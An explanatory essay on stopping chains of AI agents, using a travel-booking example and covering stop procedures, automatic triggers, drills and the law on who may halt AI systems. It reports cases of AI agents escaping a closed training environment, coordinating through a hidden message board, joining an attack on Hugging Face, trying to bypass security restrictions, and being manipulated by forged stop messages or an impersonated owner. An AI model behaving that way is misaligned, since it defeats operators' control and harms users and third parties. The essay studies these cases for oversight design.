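Training agents to obey any request to stop would create a different problem, because anyone can write such a request. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether stop messages placed in web pages could halt agents carrying out harmful tasks. The messages worked only some of the time, success depended strongly on the model, and every type also disrupted agents doing legitimate work. A competitor could use such a message to make the hotel agent abandon its booking.

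*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A program that ends the loop whenever it sees a halt notice would be similarly vulnerable if it accepted notices from any web page. The stop should therefore come through a separate channel that verifies the sender, and it should act on the agent's tools and credentials so that it works even if the model doesn't comply.

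### Stopping the trip in order

At 14:03:00, the payment agent sends the flight order. At 14:03:04, the user clicks "stop". Some of the agents work in parallel in this run, so the car agent has a booking order waiting in its queue. The system then takes six steps:

1. Refuse new actions. The gate in front of the outside services closes for this trip, so the car order can't leave the queue. The system also withdraws open approval requests, so a late click can't start another purchase.
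2. Revoke authority down the chain. The mandate and all credentials derived from it end. The credential provider blocks the €600 token if the airline hasn't used it. Only a narrow right to cancel bookings remains.
3. Establish which steps completed. Ordinary software checks the suppliers' records. The room is reserved, the car isn't booked, the calendar is unchanged and the flight is uncertain.
4. Compensate or finish what has begun, once its status is clear.
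5. Preserve the record. Nobody deletes messages, restarts agents or clears their memory until the system has saved the orders, approvals, replies and the time of the stop.
6. Set conditions for resuming, including who has to agree.

The system closes the gate before looking up the bookings because otherwise the car order could go out during the search and make the result wrong. It also closes the gate before revoking credentials because closing the gate takes effect at once, while a revocation may take longer to reach every company.

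The pending flight is the difficult part, because the airline may already have charged the card.

| What the airline confirms | Flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| It has cancelled the order | The user owes nothing | The user can cancel free of charge or keep the room for now |
| It has issued the ticket | The €600 is spent | Keep the room until the user decides whether to travel |
| It hasn't answered, or finds no order | Treat as unknown, don't order again, and ask a person at the airline | Keep the room, but watch the cancellation deadline |

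Finding no order doesn't prove that the airline will never process one (see the section on booking order). Zhu and Wang allow three results for a stop: nothing can act any more, something still can, or the evidence is missing. Their system never treats a timeout as proof that a stop worked. The trip should stay in the third category until either the airline confirms it has refused the order, or the token has expired and the airline confirms no payment went through.

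Cancelling the hotel immediately gains nothing, because the user can cancel the room free of charge until 1 May. If the ticket has gone through and the conference does not move, the user will need the room. If the flight is still uncertain as the deadline approaches, the user has to decide whether to keep the €450 room.

The user should see this uncertainty, for example as "Room reserved, free to cancel until 1 May. Car not booked. Flight payment unconfirmed." If the screen read only "trip cancelled", the user might book another flight and end up with two.

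#### When finishing is safer

Suppose the hotel agent finds a better room and reserves it at 17:50. It is about to cancel the old room, which is free to cancel until 18:00. At 17:51 the user clicks "stop" because of a problem with the flight. If everything freezes, the user has two rooms, and from 18:00 the old one costs €450. Finishing the cancellation takes a few seconds and costs nothing.

Legal scholar Noam Kolt, cited by Blycha and colleagues, notes that shutting down an agent can cause problems when other things depend on its work. Under Munirathinam's rules for a halt, an agent may take only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state and must then report what it did.

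An agent may see nearly every remaining step as necessary, so the designer should list in advance the steps it may still take after a stop. Each step should reduce what the user owes or settle something already under way, within a limit such as the €25 cancellation fee for the car. The agent should not buy the flight because "everything else is ready", since that would commit the user to another €600. If the user stopped the trip because someone may have manipulated an agent, ordinary software or a person should handle the cancellation.

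### Automatic triggers

The user may be asleep when something goes wrong, so software has to be able to start a stop. For the trip, a designer could set triggers like these:

| Trigger | Example setting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | The next payment would take the total above €1,170 | A wrong purchase within the limit |
| Rate limit | More than three payments in an hour | One large mistake |
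| Repeated failure | The same request fails three times, or 20 rounds bring no progress | Errors that look like progress |
| Missing renewal | Nobody renews the agent's authority for a minute | A faulty agent whose authority keeps being renewed |
| Unusual behaviour | A payment to a company outside the mandate | A plausible booking for the wrong month |

The settings are invented, but even crude settings would catch some glaring failures. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply would have stopped after 20.

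A spending ceiling has to count payments in progress. Suppose €650 remains, and the agents request €600 for a flight and €450 for a hotel at the same time. If the system compares each request separately with the €650, it allows both and overspends by €400. It should set the money aside before it allows a payment. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a trigger for repetitive loops. He recommends keeping their state in a shared database. That also prevents an agent from resetting its own count by restarting.

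Triggers based on clear rules can act quickly. Zhan and colleagues' software detected agents exceeding their authority in all 50 runs of one test, after a median of 136 milliseconds. In another test, which also included agents that ran past their time limit, it caught 35 of 36 faults. These violations were easy to define, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a user would dislike a hotel.

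A monitor may also catch harm that builds up over several steps. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. If agents were booking a trip in ten steps, the warning could come before the payment.

A system can intervene in a running chain without halting it completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses between "allow" and "deny": pause the agent, ask a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it or roll it back. For example, a flight agent that starts searching unfamiliar websites could lose permission to book but continue comparing fares.

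#### False alarms and late stops

A sensitive trigger stops good trips, and an insensitive one lets bad trips continue. Let P be the chance that the trip has gone wrong, L the loss a stop would prevent, and F the cost of stopping a trip that was fine. If a justified stop has no cost of its own, the software should stop when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means when

**P > F ÷ (F + L)**

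If a false alarm costs €10 and a wrong flight costs €600, stopping the trip is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong flight exceeds 1.6%. Halting every copy of the agent needs stronger evidence. If 10,000 trips are under way, a false alarm costs €100,000. If the suspected fault would ruin 500 of those trips at €600 each, halting them all is worthwhile only once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 25%.

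Even a good trigger mostly raises false alarms when problems are rare. If 1% of 10,000 trips go wrong, and the trigger catches 95% of those but also stops 2% of the good ones, it stops 95 bad trips and 198 good ones. With the same costs, it still prevents €57,000 of losses for about €2,000. But two out of three alarms are false, so the employees who handle them may start to dismiss them.

An automatic pause followed by a human decision reduces the harm from each false alarm. It works well just before a payment, when little is lost by waiting, but not in the last minutes before a cancellation deadline.

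### How long stops take

Zhan and colleagues' system took a median of 0.18 seconds after an alert to confirm that no harmful action could still get through, and 90% of the successful stops took no more than 0.55 seconds. In tests with AI models controlling real lamps and announcements in four rooms, no wrong action took effect after the alert.

These figures come from favourable conditions: the researchers supplied the alerts, most of the timed runs used scripted workers instead of AI models, and the systems were small. When they tried a workflow with 63 agents, the records of which agents had read what arrived up to 90 seconds late. None of the 22 runs reached a confirmed stop, and harmful actions followed the alert in 21 of them. The system did report the outcome as uncertain, and it released none of its blocks early.

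People can add far more delay than software does. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be closed. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. More than 90% of the time between the first contact and the stop came after the alert.

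Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents were using a software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the problem, because newly started agents had built another board within two days. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

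A faster switch would not have helped much in either case. For the trip, a provider should decide in advance which alarms stop the payment agent without anyone's agreement, and what happens if the employee on duty doesn't respond within, say, two minutes.

### Drills

A stop that nobody has tried may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. On 18 September, California's governor signed an order that, according to Stan, tells officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

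A travel company could run drills on simulated suppliers, stopping the trip at each of its ten steps and at awkward moments between them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes one such moment. If someone kills the program just after it has locked a job for its own use but before it can handle a stop signal, its command keeps running and the lock stays in place. Drills should also cover a crashed coordinating agent, a supplier that doesn't answer, and many customers clicking "stop" at once.

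Each drill should measure the time from the click to the last resulting change in the suppliers' records, since the agents' own screen may change much earlier. It should also count the good bookings lost, because staff may hesitate to use a stop that loses too many.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works, because a stop that fails one time in ten will pass a single drill 90% of the time. It takes 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing such a stop fail at least once. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause.

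### Starting again

The trip should resume only after the airline has settled the status of the flight and the user has confirmed the dates and signed a new mandate, because the old approval covered the old dates. If the stop followed a fault, someone should also find and remove the cause before restarting the agents. Otherwise they may repeat the fault, as happened with OpenAI's message board.

The agents' memory needs correcting too. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a household assistant had already read a corrupted schedule when the alert came. Airlock stopped the wrong lamp commands, but the assistant gave no correct answers for the rest of the run because the bad schedule was still in its memory. A travel agent that remembers the old conference dates could repeat its mistake with a new credential.

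Agents can also misunderstand a stop if the software describes it wrongly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records a case in which a stop closed an approval request and the software told the model "denied, do not retry". After a restart, a flight agent given that message could conclude that the user had rejected the flight, when the user had only interrupted work on the trip.

Rerunning everything from an earlier checkpoint is risky. When Zhan and colleagues did this with LangGraph, the agents repeated 25 actions in the outside world. The trip booking should instead resume from the record of completed steps, so that the hotel agent finds the existing reservation and doesn't make a second one.

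A stopped chain can also resume in stages. Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI halted internal access to a model that had tried to get around security restrictions, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. Similarly, the coordinating agent could first regain the right to search, and regain the right to pay only after the user has checked the new dates.

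## Who may stop or overrule the agents, and what the law requires

When the user clicks "stop", the travel company can halt only the agents on its own servers. At least seven parties can intervene in the example trip, and each sees and controls only part of it.

### Who can see and halt what

The deployer is the company that uses the agents to serve customers, here the travel company. The agent provider supplies the agent software, and the model provider runs the language model behind it. One firm may fill two or three of these roles.

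| Party | What it can see | What it can halt | What it can't halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approval screens, confirmations, card statement | Future steps, by rejecting them or withdrawing the mandate | Orders already accepted |
| Deployer | Its own agents' messages and logs | Its own agents, their tools and credentials | The hotel chain's agent |
| Agent provider | Faults across many customers, if they share their logs | The copies it hosts | Copies on customers' own servers |
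| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model | New output from the model | Actions the model has already requested |
| Merchant | Orders that reach it | Its own bookings | Bookings elsewhere |
| Payment firm | Amount, payee and mandate | A payment that hasn't gone through | The booking itself |
| Public authority | Mostly what companies report | Whatever the law lets it order companies to halt | Most systems directly, since it doesn't run them |

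The party that notices a problem often can't stop it. A hotel clerk who sees three rooms reserved for one guest can query the rooms but not the flight. The payment firm can refuse the €600 but can't know that the user meant May, not June. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that this mismatch is the central legal problem with stopping AI agents. Legal authority, technical capacity and knowledge of the danger belong to different parties, and the party that profits from the system may have little incentive to stop it.

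Someone outside the trip can also stop the agents for unrelated reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public model didn't return worldwide until 1 July. A travel company whose agents depended on it could have lost those agents halfway through a booking, and would have needed another way to cancel rooms before the free cancellation period ended.

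### Dividing the duties by contract

How much one company can do depends on the rules it shares with the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations in a report for the Australian government published in August.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can halt them all. The example trip is governed this way if the travel company runs the coordinating agent and all five sub-agents. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, as when the hotel chain runs the hotel agent and has a contract with the travel company. In an open environment, an agent deals with unknown parties and no common rules apply. The travel company can protect itself by treating every message as untrusted and limiting what its own agents may do, but it can't make the other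 side stop.

Contracts are important in federated systems for two reasons. Each company holds only its own logs, so nobody can reconstruct the whole chain of actions alone. And once an agent has made a commitment to another company, the agent's owner can't reverse it alone. The remedies are cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.

A contract between the travel company and the hotel chain could include these terms, adapted from the measures that Reid and colleagues list:

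| Term | What it could require for the trip |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions | "Reserve" means a free hold, and "book" means a commitment to pay |
| Approval points | Neither agent may commit to more than €450 without a person's approval |
| Clearance period | A booking becomes final 30 minutes after both agents confirm the terms |
| Stop requests | The hotel chain obeys a signed stop request within one minute and reports what remains open |
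| Incident reports | Each side tells the other about suspected manipulation within an hour |
| Records | Each side signs the log of its own agent's actions |
| Disputes and liability | A named arbitrator decides, and the side whose agent broke the terms pays |

The stop-request term and all the times and amounts are invented. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a set of terms or measure how well any of them work. In discussions with companies, they found that few yet deliberately connect agents across business functions, so there is little experience to draw on.

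One of their examples shows what a clearance period could prevent. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent negotiates for several days but checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The supplier has done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. If the deal had stayed provisional for a day, the buyer could have withdrawn.

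A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a breach usually leads to compensation after the harm. Without a contract, a coordinated stop depends on goodwill. When the Conficker computer worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies and internet registries volunteered to contain it. A participant quoted in *The Law of Stop* recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything "because they'd quit." Reid and colleagues add that when a failure spreads through infrastructure many companies share, no single operator can halt it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

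### Four kinds of stop

For any means of stopping a machine, Perez asks what someone can stop, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He applies these questions to four kinds of system, each difficult to stop in a different way.

An escalator has the simplest stop because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. But people don't always press it. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One later case doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that a travel app should show its stop button before users need it.

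Trained operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because cutting the power at once can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent. Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A travel company could give hotel staff a similar right to report a suspicious booking to someone who can halt the trip.

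On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. A passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and the controllers have to coordinate the stop.

AI agents combine these difficulties. Several companies share control, an abrupt halt can cause losses, and orders already sent keep having effects. Unlike an escalator or a train, a capable agent might also work around the stop. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them can leave something running, and cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

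### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Of 1,400 incidents, the study excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
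| A company's decision to withdraw or suspend it | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

Perez didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so the 80% doesn't measure how often people tried to stop these systems and failed. When a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as "no stop". A wrong €600 ticket would count the same way even if the travel company fixed its agents the next morning. The database probably also misses many successful stops, because prevented harms rarely make the news.

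In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. For agents, the technology was missing more often, in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about travel booking. Perez found only two incidents in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped.

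#### What coding by language models limits

Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident using summaries and up to eight reports per incident. Perez wrote the classification rules, settled some disagreements himself and used fixed rules for the rest. This made it feasible to classify all 1,400 incidents, but two models can make the same mistake. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez chose 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them and changed five.

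The finding that most systems weren't stopped is fairly robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, the system wasn't stopped in 82.6%.

The finding that legal authority was usually missing is much weaker. The instructions told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although one could also blame the lack of reliable detection technology. Both models cited that instruction in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

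### Seven binding rules out of forty

*The Law of Stop* also surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

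The count of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty entries are US state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. Counting them as one entry would make it seven out of 28. Several other entries, such as company policies and the OECD's principles, were never meant to be binding.

The contents of the seven support Perez's argument better than their number does, because none sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may start again. Perez proposes requiring whoever controls each of the six places to be able to stop the system there, giving public authorities emergency powers over the companies that host models and carry agents' requests, and letting independent evaluators see the evidence.

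Because some stops will fail, Perez would also delay when certain actions become final. US rules already do something similar for air travel by requiring airlines to let customers hold a fare or cancel free of charge for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure. Under such a rule, the €600 flight in the example trip could be undone for a day before it became final.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

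Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The provider has to build these functions, and the deployer has to assign competent people to use them. Under Article 26, a deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that the deployer depends on the provider's instructions to recognise such a risk. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies a halt,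 and no public authority may operate the stop control itself.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the EU institutions agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An ordinary trip booking usually falls outside Article 14 because travel isn't among the act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, border control, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The act classifies systems by their purpose, not by the size of a particular loss, even though losing €600 on a wrong ticket may be serious for the user. If the travel company offered payment in instalments and used an agent to judge whether customers could afford it, that agent would probably be high-risk, while the flight agent would not.

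### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which can apply to any industry, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

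Most of the agents' choices probably don't reach this threshold. Ranking one hotel above another doesn't significantly affect the user. Buying the ticket has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but the user asked for that contract, so the exceptions may well apply. The article matters more when a company's software makes a decision against the user. If the car rental firm's software refuses the user instalment credit because of a poor score, the user may be able to demand that a person reconsider.

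A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

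Article 22 helps the user challenge a decision, usually after the company has made it, but it doesn't give the user a way to halt a chain of agents within seconds.

### Korea, the United States and Singapore

| Rule | Who may stop what | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The deployer's overseer may interrupt a high-risk system | The article sets no threshold | Binding, but postponed |
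| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | When needed to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Binding, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order large AI developers to limit or shut down a system | After a serious incident that the bill defines | Not law |
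| Singapore's framework for agents | The company using the agents decides | At checkpoints the company chooses | Voluntary |

Korea has the most direct public power of the four, but it covers only danger to people, so the government couldn't use it to stop a wrong hotel booking. Perez doubts that it would work well in an emergency, because any agency may make the request and the law doesn't specify which one should. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact AI. It lets the science minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, but adds no power to halt a running system.

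The US bill would require developers above certain computing-power and revenue thresholds to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. A company ordered to take any of these steps could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill targets catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't protect a traveller from a mistaken purchase.

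Singapore's framework is the only one of the four that deals directly with cases like the trip, including approval before payments. IMDA recommends that companies define the responsibilities of their own staff and of outside suppliers, because it can be unclear who is accountable when several parties are involved. A travel company can apply this advice immediately, but a customer can't sue it merely for ignoring the framework.

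### Required approvals or proof that oversight works

Lawmakers who want human control over agents can require a person to approve particular actions, such as every payment above €200. Or they can let the company choose the method and require evidence that its oversight catches mistakes.

A required approval is easy to understand and easy to check, for example by confirming that the user approved a payment before it went through. EU law already has such rules. Online payments usually need the payer's authentication, as described earlier, and the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

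But a company can meet such a rule with a gate that catches very little, like the one in Anthropic's experiment. *The Law of Stop* cites a study by the legal scholar Ben Green of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies make the algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. Perez also gives an aviation example. Pilots must break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, even though they are trained and their own lives are at stake.

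Under a rule that requires proof of results, a regulator could ask a travel company to show that its combined checks stop, say, 90% of test bookings with a wrong date, and let the company choose whether people or software do the checking. This approach suits fast chains of agents, where IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee everything continuously. The company could also remove approvals that only tire its users.

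The proof is hard to trust because the company would choose the test cases and could choose easy ones. Small firms may also have too few bookings to measure anything. Perez finds a similar weakness in existing law, which often leaves the regulated company to judge whether the threshold for a stop has been reached. An outside tester could help, but someone would have to pay for the tests and decide what counts as a pass.

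Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of approval. If approval is only meant to catch errors, the law has no reason to require a person when software catches more of them. But if approval also lets people decide what happens to their own money, health information or legal rights, software can't replace it, however accurate the software is.

I think the law should require approval for only a few kinds of action, mainly irreversible commitments that the user hasn't already authorised within clear limits, and should require evidence for the rest. Where it requires approval, it should also require the screen to show the facts a person needs to decide. A rule covering every action would be easier to write, but it would bring back approval fatigue.

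### When the user approved the mistake

Suppose the user asked for a flight in May, the agent proposed one in June, and the user clicked "approve". The travel company may argue that the user accepted the date. That argument is reasonable if the screen clearly showed "3 June", but weak if it showed only a flight number and a price.

Legal scholars call a person who takes the blame without having real control a "liability sponge". *The Law of Stop* traces the term to Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang. A company has an incentive to keep such a person in the process, even if they can't prevent anything, because the person's approval seems to move responsibility away from the company.

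No general rule in the EU or the US settles who pays for a mistake that a user approved on an agent's advice. It depends on the contract, consumer law and who was careless, and courts may divide the loss. Under the EU's Package Travel Directive, which covers a situation close to the example, a trader who agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during booking, but not for those attributable to the traveller. If the travel company sells the flight, hotel and car as a package, the dispute would probably be about whether approving the wrong date makes the error attributable to the traveller.

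The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It is unlikely to help because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wasted ticket.

An approval should shift responsibility to the user only if the user could have made a real decision. That depends on what the screen showed, whether an ordinary person could understand it, how long the user had to answer, and whether they could refuse without a penalty.

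| What the user approved | Could the user judge it? | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket clearly dated 3 June instead of 3 May | Yes | Shared, because the agent made the error and the user could have seen it |
| A fare with "conditions apply", which turned out to be non-refundable | Only by searching for the terms | Mainly the travel company |
| "Send itinerary.pdf to Anna?", with the passport number hidden in the file | No | The travel company |
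| A 6:40 departure that the user later regrets | Yes | The user |

This table describes what would be fair, and courts may decide differently. IMDA recommends telling users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. That is useful, but a warning to "check all details carefully" doesn't help users who can't see them.

If every approval click shifted the loss to the user, the company would also have less financial reason to prevent mistakes. In the earlier invented example, wrong bookings cost an average of €18 per flight. Suppose a program that compares the date with the user's request costs 10 cents per booking and prevents half of that loss, or €9. If the user always pays for approved mistakes, the company gains nothing directly by installing it. Making the company pay when the user couldn't judge the step gives it a reason to improve the agent and the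 screen. If it also had to pay when the user ignored a clear date, users would have less reason to check, and the company might raise its prices to cover their carelessness.

The travel company may be able to recover its costs from another company. For example, its contract with the hotel chain can require the chain to pay if the chain's agent supplied the wrong terms. The user shouldn't have to work out which of five agents made the mistake before getting a refund. Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. The simplest arrangement for the user is for one company to handle the claim and then settle with the others.

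Either side will need proof of what the user saw. The company should give the user a copy of the approval record described earlier, including the offer as it appeared on screen. If the company can't produce that record, it shouldn't be able to rely on the user's click as approval.
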